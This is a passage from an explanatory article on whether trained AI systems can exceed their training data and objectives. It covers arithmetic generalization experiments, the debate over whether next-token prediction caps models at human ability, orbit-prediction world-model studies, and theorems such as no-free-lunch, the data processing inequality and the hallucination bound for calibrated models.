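# Limits on how far a trained AI system's capabilities can exceed its training

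## What it means for a system to exceed its training

A trained AI system is a program whose behavior comes more from examples and scores than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a computer changes those numbers step by step until the network does well on some measure. Engineers supply the training data, the examples the system learns from, such as text or game records. They also choose the objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as prediction accuracy or win rate. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can end up with abilities that neither its data nor its objective supplied, partly because they mean different things by the question.

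### How a language model learns

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through several stages of training. The first and longest is pretraining. The model works through a large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the objective as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$$

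where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Training pushes this sum up. The model loses score whenever it gave a low probability to what the author wrote, and it makes no difference whether what the author wrote was true. The product of pretraining is a base model, which continues whatever text a user puts in front of it.

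The next stage is post-training, which *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, divides into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model form by having it imitate sample answers. Preference tuning teaches it taste, using human judgments about which of two answers is better. The third kind is reinforcement learning against a program, in which the model makes attempts and those that score well become more likely. The program that scores them is called a verifier, and it checks whether an answer is right, as a proof checker, a test suite or the rules of a game can. In the simplest version, the model answers a question whose correct answer is on file and receives a reward if the verifier finds that the two agree, so nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy.

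This last method has become the usual way to get language models to reason, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Developers have extended it to tasks that a program can check only in part, using a rubric instead of an answer key. Some systems outside language, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, learned without any human examples.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published every stage of one family of models. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected text on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on a set of long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, and post-training took roughly nine. The selected text included instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model had been trained on more than raw web text.

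### Four limits

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy advised people to think of querying a chatbot as "asking the average data labeler" (reposted in Willison, 2024). *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, from the newsletter Programmable Mutter, treats AI as a new way of organizing and coordinating human intelligence rather than as the equal of an individual mind. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that learning to predict humans is enough, in principle, to surpass them. These claims are closer to answers to three different questions than to one, because each puts the limit on capability in a different place. At least four such limits are worth distinguishing.

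The lowest of the four limits that matter here is the ability of the best single person in the data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls exceeding this limit "transcendence". *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says a model $h$ transcends its sources when $R(h) > \max_i R(f_i)$, where $R$ is the average score on some set of test questions and $f_i$ is expert $i$. Its example is a chatbot that talks equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. Whether a model meets the condition depends heavily on the test questions. The chatbot may beat every human contributor on questions drawn from all three fields, but the best cryptographer may still beat it on cryptography alone.

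Above that lies the combined knowledge of everyone in the data. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, has a formal way to tell it from the first limit. Let $a$ be the correct answer to a question, $\bar a$ the computer's answer and $\hat a_i$ the answer of person $i$. "Strong" superhuman performance means

$$E[(a-\bar a)^2] \le \min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$$

so that the computer's average error is no larger than that of the best person. "Super-strong" performance moves the minimum inside the average:

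$$E[(a-\bar a)^2] \le E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$$

A stricter standard compares the system, on each question, with the contributor to its training data who answers that question best. To exceed this standard, the system must correctly answer at least one question that every contributor gets wrong.

Even outperforming every individual contributor is a weaker test than it seems. Suppose a question needs one fact from a cryptographer and another from a lawyer. Neither can answer it alone, so a model that combines the two facts outperforms both, but the two could have found the answer in a short conversation. Passing the second limit in full means reaching an answer that the contributors would not reach by conferring. It is difficult to decide how long they may confer, because a group given a few centuries would make most future scientific discoveries.

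A third limit is the information in the data, which can include more than any of the people represented there know. Cunningham imagines a model trained on a long record of astronomical observations containing a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If the model learns the cycle, it can predict better than every astronomer using only the record. To exceed the information itself, the model would have to be reliably right about something the record doesn't determine, such as the position of a planet that nobody observed and that had no effect on anything observed. Without a new observation, it could do this only by luck or because an assumption built into it happened to be correct.

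The fourth limit is the behavior that the objective rewards. Cunningham's astronomy case shows how it differs from the third. If the model is asked in question-and-answer form where Venus will be in June, the best-scoring continuation is the answer a person would give, based on a mistaken theory. If the prompt is instead the start of a log entry reporting where observers saw Venus in June, the best-scoring continuation is the true position. The same parameters could support both answers, and the form of the prompt determines which one the model gives. A system exceeds this limit if it has a skill that never raised its score in training, or that lowered it. Changing the objective moves the limit. Human ratings reward what people recognize as good, which is often better than what they can write themselves. A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards any method of reaching it, including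 methods no person has used, but does not reward a clear explanation.

### An example: adding two-digit numbers

An addition table for the numbers 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. Suppose a learner is shown 9,000 of them, picked at random, and then tested. It might have memorized those 9,000 and have to guess the rest. It might fill in the missing 1,000 correctly. Or it might also add three-digit numbers, even though the table only adds numbers up to 99.

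Generalization is correct performance on cases that were absent from the training data, so the memorizer shows none. Filling the gaps and adding longer numbers are different kinds of generalization. If 47 + 85 is missing, it was left out by chance, since it was as likely to be selected as any other entry, but 347 + 285 could not have been selected. Such longer sums are out of distribution, meaning that they differ from the training data in a way that matters for the task. *Tropical Attention* (2025) treats success on numbers of a size absent from training as the clearest sign that a model has learned the rule rather than a lookup table.

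Small networks easily fill gaps in their training data. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) had nearly mastered the two-digit addition table after training on about 1,500 of its 10,000 entries. This is possible because every entry is a number for its row plus a number for its column, so 200 numbers determine the whole table. A standard algorithm for completing such tables began to succeed at about the same point. That algorithm fails when a whole row is empty, but in a three-digit version, the experimenters removed 500 of the 1,000 numbers from training, and a transformer that wrote its answers last digit first still got essentially every sum with those numbers right. When they instead removed the digit 5 from the ones place, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%.

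For at least one small network, memorizing answers was harder than learning to add. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained the network on three quarters of the 16,384 possible sums of two seven-digit binary numbers. Within 50 passes through the data, it was almost perfect on the remaining quarter. They then replaced the answers with random strings, so the network could only memorize them. After 1,000 passes it had 87.8% of the training answers right and had not improved on the unseen cases.

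Whether a test item falls inside or outside the training data depends on how the item is described. No sum containing any of the 500 missing numbers could have appeared in training, so as whole numbers they are outside it. But each of their digits had appeared in each position, so as strings of digits they look familiar. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) puts items that have the same parts in a new order in a separate category, between items identical to the training items and items with wholly new parts.

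The measure of distance from the training data also matters. Maltoni and Ferrara left blocks of 4,096 neighboring sums out of their network's training data. The network answered all of the missing sums correctly when they were neighbors as strings of digits, but 93.7% when they were neighbors in value, with both numbers between 32 and 95. A block that forms one large gap in the data by one measure forms many small, scattered gaps by the other.

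Networks usually fail on numbers longer than those they trained on, and these are also the hardest cases to classify as inside or outside the training. Experimenters often set the boundary by convention. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, counts binary sums of fewer than 20 digits as in distribution and sums of 20 or more digits as out of distribution. A transformer that practices only addition tends to break down past its training length, but *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that it can go further if it also practices related tasks on longer inputs. Longer addition is then only partly outside its training, because it has seen inputs of that length but not the sums themselves. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), networks of two other types saw demonstrations of five-digit addition carried out step by step with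 a tool, and could then add 1,000-digit numbers without error. Without the tool format, they hardly got past the training length.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues first trained a network on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer and then trained on its own answers. It ended up nearly perfect at 100 digits. That is about six times the length of the longest sums people supplied, but the network had trained on its own answers at each length along the way. Whether it exceeded its training therefore depends on whether those answers count as training data.

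The boundary is harder to find with large language models, because their pretraining text surely includes three-digit sums and probably includes textbooks on how to do them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by working at a small scale. It trains a model on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so a typo would be new to the model.

A system can also fail on inputs from within its training distribution. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on 0.4% of the million possible sums of two three-digit numbers. An ordinary transformer got 1% of the unseen sums right, while a version with a built-in tendency to line up matching digits got 60%. The paper classes both results as in-distribution. Both runs used the same data and objective, so the gain came from the design of the network. Any account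 of what the training supplied therefore has to include what the designers knew about addition.

### Three questions and the evidence for them

Three questions follow. Which of the four limits, if any, can a trained system exceed? What can we learn from humans, who prove theorems although evolution presumably never selected them for it? And can anyone predict how systems without that evolutionary origin will develop?

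A theorem about whether a model can exceed its training is certain only under its assumptions. For example, one theorem shows that a model can outperform all of its sources if it always gives its most likely answer. As Abreu and colleagues point out, this theorem assumes that the sources make unrelated mistakes, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement where they all share a misconception. For theorems that set an upper limit on capabilities, we also need to check that the assumptions hold for the systems in question.

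In an experiment, researchers can decide exactly what the learner sees, so they can say with confidence what was missing. But the networks they train are usually small. Maltoni and Ferrara's has 701,000 parameters and Lee and colleagues' has 14 million, while the larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. A small network's failure after training on a few thousand sums is weak evidence about a large one. A success is more informative because it shows that the result is possible, though it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in a model trained on most of the web.

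When one of the most capable AI systems proves a conjecture that mathematicians had left open, as happened several times in 2026, it cannot have copied the finished proof from them. But outsiders cannot search its training data to see how much of the argument was already there. The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiers start from models whose developers have not released the pretraining data. If test questions have leaked into those data, a reward unrelated to the right answer can appear to work as well as a correct one. The group released the data for Olmo 3 so that others could check for such leaks, but Olmo 3 did not prove the conjectures.

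## Does predicting human text cap a model at human ability?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting human text can take more ability than writing it. A GPT, one of OpenAI's language models, is a predictor, so it has to give a high probability to the words that a particular person really wrote, while an imitator only has to produce text that could have come from a person. People who expect language models to stop at human level often argue that because pretraining rewards a model for matching text humans wrote, even a perfect model could only be as good as those humans. Yudkowsky disputes that conclusion.

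### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky argues that predicting text may take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reads from left to right, so it meets the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. With large primes this is vastly harder than multiplying, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage it.

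The results section of a scientific paper is a less artificial case. Its numbers record what happened in an experiment. To predict them from the methods section, a model would have to work out the result of the experiment, which the scientists didn't know when they started.

Yudkowsky's third case is human error. A predictor has to work out which mistake a person will make, which the person doesn't need to do to make it. He compares the predictor to an actress who correctly guesses the errors her character would make. Reproducing those errors on stage doesn't make her as error-prone as the character.

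Some text on the internet records things no human could have done. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No* gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. A person may have uploaded the games, but a model that predicted the moves very well would have to play chess about as well as Stockfish.

### Splitting the loss in two

The training objective makes the argument more precise. Take the text so far as given. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that token $x$ comes next, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The log loss, $-\log q(x)$ for the token that really came next, is just the pretraining objective with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Its expected value splits into two terms:

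$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[-\log p(x)]}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]}_{\text{divergence of the model from it}}$$

The entropy is the unpredictability that remains even for a reader who knows the true probabilities, and training cannot change it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when they match. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by lowering the divergence.

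Human ability doesn't appear in this formula. Anyone who guesses the next token, including the best expert, also has some divergence from $p$. As long as the expert's divergence is above zero, a model can get a lower loss than the expert, and the objective still rewards improvement beyond the expert's level.

For an example with small primes, suppose the list gives 64,777 and then its factors, 211 and 307, with the smaller one first. A model that has learned only that a three-digit prime comes next, and assigns equal probability to all 143 of them, has a loss of $\log_2 143$, or about 7.2 bits. If it has also learned that the smaller factor can't exceed the square root of the product, 29 candidates remain and the loss falls to 4.9 bits. If it can factor the product, the loss is zero. The product determines the factors, so the entropy is zero and all of the loss in the first two cases is divergence.

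If somebody types random words, nearly all of the loss is entropy, so a more capable model can predict them only slightly better.

Average loss is also a poor guide to the abilities people care about. Ward A, a commenter under Yudkowsky's post, points out that the objective gives as much weight to guessing "rainy" after "It was a" as to naming the country whose capital is Nairobi. Ward A thinks GPT-2, a 2019 model, was already better than humans at predicting almost all text, except the small part people concentrate their effort on, such as answers to math tests. A model can therefore have a lower average loss than humans and still be bad at mathematics.

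### Objections to the argument

In a reply to the post, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that predicting text doesn't cap a model at human level. He objects to Yudkowsky's further claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human", from which Yudkowsky infers that GPTs probably don't think as humans do. Kulveit says that part of what human brains do is predict what the senses will report, and that doing this perfectly would require understanding everything understandable in the observable universe. Neither task has an upper limit, so text prediction is harder only if one compares near-perfect prediction with ordinary human performance.

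Kulveit's other objection, which matters more for the question of limits, is that the difficulty of an objective is very weak evidence of what a system will learn from it. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers because the reward is large, and they don't get any better at it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, makes the same point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games isn't impressive. In terms of the formula, there may be a lot of divergence that no practical network can remove.

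Limited resources also weaken the argument about errors. Kulveit divides a person's mistakes into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to repeat the faulty reasoning behind it, and predicting random ones would take more resources than it is worth. A network with a limited number of parameters might therefore predict people by imitating them, because that takes the fewest resources.

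Christiano asks whether a model does its most useful thinking internally, to predict what people will write, or in the human-style reasoning it writes out. One could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or have it write the step-by-step reasoning of a person trying to work this out. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, some of the model's ability consists of steps it copied from humans. Christiano thinks each method is better in some respects, because models also have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. He expects AI to transform the world well before prediction is close to perfect, so he considers the balance between the two an empirical question.

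A commenter called titotal imagines a GPT trained on every game of chess between humans and none involving a computer. It would become very good at predicting the world champion's moves, titotal says, but Stockfish would still easily beat it because Stockfish's objective is to win. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton holds the more general view that imitation cannot be both good and novel. The formula supports part of titotal's argument. A model with zero divergence would write exactly the kind of text it had trained on, so its games would be no better on average than human games, however much ability it took to predict them.

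Tom Shlomi replies that texts often give the outcome before the events. He argues that if the game records in the training data name the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor given a header that says White wins would play superhuman chess as White. This is too optimistic for a model of human games. The header makes strong moves more likely, because it weights the probability of each move by the chance that White wins after it. But a move that humans almost never play still gets a very low probability. The header would improve the model's play, though probably not to Stockfish's level. Later experiments produced chess models that beat the players they learned from.

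Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he meant a narrower claim, that being an actual human isn't enough to do a GPT's task. He was responding to people who think training on human text can't teach a model abilities that humans lack. The reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagree about this reply. One accuses him of making a bold claim and then retreating to a modest one. Another thinks the post was only ever about which direction the objective pushes a model that has reached human level. The narrower claim is correct and is enough to defeat the argument for a human ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect any particular model to exceed human level.

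### Tycho Brahe's record of Mars

The website If Anyone Builds It illustrates the argument with an example from the history of astronomy. In the late 1500s, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets without finding the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used the data to show that planets move in ellipses, which led to Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation. In the website's thought experiment, an AI trained only on texts written up to 1601 has never heard of Brahe and has to predict each position of Mars in his journal. Mars occasionally seems to move backwards across the sky. Predicting these reversals lowers the model's loss, so training would strengthen whatever parts of the model can work out how planets move.

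Cunningham's imaginary astronomers also kept a record that contained more than they knew, but the website goes further in claiming that the AI would have every reason to develop scientific insights that Brahe never had. Predicting the motion of Mars better than Brahe could doesn't require understanding why it moves as it does, since Kepler could do so without Newton's theory.

### A model that learned orbits

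Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits also acquires Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, encoded the planets' positions as sequences totaling 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On solar systems it hadn't seen, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Compared with guessing that the planet stays where it is, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

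Vafa and colleagues then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalizes from a small amount of new data. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and it determines what happens next. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 values of some simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. A model that relied on the state should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. This model's predictions often differed between similar states, and were often similar for states that were very different.

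In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Then they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when the researchers applied it to a simple method that had access to the true state.

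A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests an explanation. A transformer trained on lists of moves picked a legal next move 99.9% of the time. But when researchers fine-tuned such models to reconstruct the board, some often produced boards that had misplaced pieces but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The pretraining objective had only rewarded distinctions that affect the next token. Still, the transformer had learned a good deal about the board from pretraining. After fine-tuning to predict which color had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without pretraining.

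Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller test to three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the orbits from five solar systems, along with the true force at ten points in each system, and had to estimate the force at the remaining points. Most of each model's estimates were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the test measured whether the models would recognize that the law applied.

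### Did the model lack the physics?

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the study tests whether models have so far made the leap from prediction to a model of the world, not whether they can. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the term "foundation model", which normally means a large model with broad training data and many uses. This is a fair complaint about how much the main result can show, because the network was trained only on orbits and was about a three-hundredth of the size of the larger Olmo 3 model.

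*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious challenge. It argues that the test destroyed the knowledge it was meant to detect, because fine-tuning changes the network's parameters. In the data that Internò and colleagues reconstructed for the force test, every star had the same mass, so the network could lower its error there while losing information about speed and distance. They repeated the experiment with the network frozen and trained only a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the truth, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from what the network had computed.

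This shows that the network contained a good deal of information about force. It doesn't show that the network used this information to predict orbits, a weakness of such probes that Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out. The formula Internò and colleagues recovered is also only approximate. It contains a $1/r^2$ term plus another term that depends on distance and mass.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure to the original model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the network represented neighboring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and it never fully learned how the bins were arranged. As a result, it couldn't reliably calculate distances, or the gravitational forces that depend on them.

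Liu and colleagues instead fed the coordinates in as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so the network would learn to cope with its own small errors. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, its internal values encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, they encoded the forces better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions, which had learned something closer to Kepler's account than Newton's, made better predictions.

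This counts against the idea that pressure to predict leads by itself to deeper theories. In this setting, the objective favored fitting a curve over working out forces. The narrower claim about Brahe still holds, because he never found Kepler's ellipses either, so a model that learned them from his journal would have surpassed him. But the experiments don't show that his journal would be enough to learn them from, since the networks trained on large numbers of clean, simulated orbits, while Brahe had one solar system and imperfect instruments.

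Changes to the objective can also help. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer of about the same size on 100,000 simulated orbits. In some runs the model also had to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the average squared error of its long forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The size of the benefit is uncertain because the plain model's error varied enormously between training runs. When both versions received velocities and masses as inputs, the gap narrowed to 0.23 without the extra objective and 0.14 with it, and the objective helped in only three of five paired runs. The researchers also supplied some of the physics by choosing which quantity the model should report.

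The orbit studies support Kulveit's emphasis on the system over the task. Next-token prediction did not cap the networks at human ability in any of them, but what the networks learned changed with how they received coordinates, how many past positions they could see and which extra objectives they trained on. Whether a model exceeds human ability therefore depends on its architecture, data and computing power, and for current systems also on other kinds of training. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted that a model that only predicts human text was already a theoretical case by 2024, because developers had added synthetic data and training on human feedback.

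## What information theory and learning theory rule out

The formula for next-token prediction does not limit a model to human ability. Some people look for a limit in more general theorems about what any learner can get out of its data. The three most important here are the no-free-lunch theorems, the data processing inequality, and a bound on how often language models make false statements. All three have been proved, so the dispute is over their assumptions and whether real AI systems meet them.

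### No learner is best in every possible world

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates a result from 1996 about learning from examples. Averaged over all the ways in which answers could depend on questions, every learner does equally well on questions outside its training data. (The way of scoring errors has to meet some technical conditions.)

Suppose again that the addition table for the numbers 0 to 99 has 9,000 visible entries and 1,000 missing ones. Each missing entry could be any number from 0 to 198, and every way of filling them in is equally likely. A learner that has worked out addition then has a 1 in 199 chance of getting a given missing entry right, and so does a learner that always answers 7. The visible entries are the same however the missing ones are filled in, so they give no reason to expect one learner to do better than the other.

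The theorem also covers methods for choosing between learners. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, tests several learners on it and picks the best. Wolpert imagines a second researcher who does the same and picks the worst. On average over all possible worlds, the two researchers' picks perform equally well. Almost every scientist would still choose the first method, and Wolpert thinks they are relying on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

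For the related problem of searching for the input with the best score, Wolpert gives a formula that separates the algorithm from the world. Let $f$ be a possible problem and $P(f)$ the probability that the world poses it. Let $D_{\mathcal A}(f)$ be 1 if algorithm $\mathcal A$ achieves performance $\phi$ on $f$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(\phi \mid \mathcal A)=\sum_f P(f)\,D_{\mathcal A}(f)$$

An algorithm does well when the first factor, which does not depend on the algorithm, aligns with the second, which does not depend on the world.

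Wolpert accepts that we don't live in an average of all possible worlds, and says the theorems are no reason to believe that we do. But averaging over all possible distributions $P$ gives the same tie, so this point alone doesn't justify a particular learner. One has to argue that our world suits that learner, and not just that it has some structure.

So any system that succeeds beyond its data does so because its assumptions happen to fit this world. For example, the small transformer completed the addition table from 1,500 entries because its design and training suited it to tables with a simple rule behind them. This does not limit AI relative to humans. Wolpert also applies the theorems to scientists, who have to generalize from the experiments they have done to the ones they haven't.

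### Processing adds no information about the source

The data processing inequality looks more like a real ceiling. Let $W$ be something in the world, $X$ the data collected about it, and $Y$ anything computed from those data. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state it in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*,

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $W$ is the position of a planet and an astronomer's record $X$ leaves two positions equally likely, no calculation on the record will settle which is right.

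The inequality assumes that $Y$ depends on $W$ only through $X$. Pointing a telescope at the planet breaks this assumption. A model that trains on its own writing still satisfies it, so that writing can't give the model information about the planet that the original training text lacked. This seems to imply that synthetic data is worthless and that a model can never know more than its sources.

This inference is flawed because Shannon's theory, from which the inequality comes, does not account for the computation needed to extract information. Factoring 64,777 adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the number already determines its factors. In the same sense, axioms contain every theorem that follows from them, and the rules of chess contain everything AlphaZero learned from them. Yet extracting the facts that a few pages of rules determine can take an enormous amount of computation.

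The inequality therefore limits what a model can learn about questions its data leave open, but it doesn't limit how many of the data's implications the model can work out, including those that people haven't yet worked out.

### Information for a learner with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that does take computation into account. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

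$$P^*=\arg\min_P\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the program that minimizes their sum, the first term is called epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited time can find in the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that learner.

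Under this definition, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is only $k$. Finzi and colleagues prove that if such generators exist, as cryptographers assume, the time-bounded entropy is close to $n$ for any observer limited to polynomial time. The epiplexity stays close to a small constant, so all the new information is useless.

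Other short programs produce structure. The researchers took a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated it 48 times by a rule that sets each cell according to its own state and its two neighbors'. Eight bits specify any such rule, so programs that use different rules are nearly identical. The researchers then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produced something trivial, which the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. Rule 30 produced something that looked random, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produced something with a lot to learn. The models kept improving slowly throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was much higher.

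A further experiment bears on whether a model can learn more than its source contains. A program made a table of the probabilities with which each of eight symbols follows another. It printed the table with some symbols' probabilities missing, then generated a sequence of 512 symbols from the full table. The program only had to look up probabilities, while a model predicting the sequence also had to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The trained models' loss matched the best achievable by combining lookup and estimation. They had learned a method of estimation that the program never used, which fits Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can require abilities that writing it doesn't.

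The task was harder when some of the starting cells of rule 30 were hidden. The computation needed to reach the best possible loss then grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. The data still contained everything a perfect predictor would need, but a practical learner would soon run out of time as more cells were hidden.

The format of the training data also affects what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same Shannon information, but the board-first version was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it were later better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

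Finzi and colleagues note that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to it. They also prove only that, for some data, epiplexity grows at least logarithmically with the data's length, which is far less than their experimental estimates for natural text. Still, one proven case of information growing through computation is enough to disprove the general claim that it can't.

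### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

The third theorem, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. No amount of computation can recover such a fact if it isn't in the training data. Kalai and Vempala contrast these with systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, which a model can get right without having seen them.

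In their simplified world, each training document contains at most one fact, and every statement in the documents is true. The key quantity is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents $n$. Later work calls this the monofact rate, written $\hat\mu$. It estimates the probability that the next document will contain a new fact, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953. The method works because, if one document is removed from the collection, any fact it contained is missing from the rest exactly when that fact appeared only once. If 20% of the documents contain such facts, about 20% of future documents should contain facts that the collection lacks.

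Now suppose that the model is calibrated, which for Kalai and Vempala means that the statements to which it gives any particular probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in the source of the training text. A calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on statements it hasn't seen, because that is how often new ones turn up. But nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model can't tell which are true, so about 20% of what it generates should be false, or "hallucinated".

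The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rate $g(H)$ at which the model generates false statements satisfies

$$g(H)\ \ge\ \hat\mu-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $s$ measures how heavily false statements outnumber true ones (by a factor of at least $e^s$). With a monofact rate of 0.2, a miscalibration of 0.02, a million documents and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.005. If false statements outnumber true ones by a very large factor, the term before it is negligible, and the model must generate false statements at least 17% of the time.

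The strongest assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity, is that after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have equal expected probability of appearing in text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that without the second condition, the error term grows with the number of documents, and the bound no longer rules anything out once that number exceeds roughly the ratio of unseen statements to true ones.

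Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination isn't inevitable. A model that only repeated statements from its training data would never make a false one. It would be badly calibrated, because it would give no probability to new facts, but a user might prefer it. They point out that post-training reduced both hallucination and calibration in GPT-4. The bound also doesn't explain every kind of error. Most published articles appear in many places online, so few of them count as facts seen once, and a model has no statistical reason to invent references.

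This limit on capability is narrower than it looks, because a person who has read the same documents as a calibrated model can't know arbitrary facts missing from them either.

### Extending the bound to discoveries

Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Taken literally, this would make discovery almost impossible, because any new statement would almost certainly be false. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption of equal likelihood with one closer to scientific practice, where some untested ideas are much more plausible than others.

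They divide all statements into three groups: those that the training data contain or settle, a "frontier" of plausible unseen candidates, and a vast number of others, nearly all of them false. Given the training data, each frontier statement is true with probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both strictly between 0 and 1. A discovery is a true statement from the frontier.

This immediately fixes an exchange rate between discoveries and false statements. Among the frontier statements that a model generates, the expected ratio of true to false lies between

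$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

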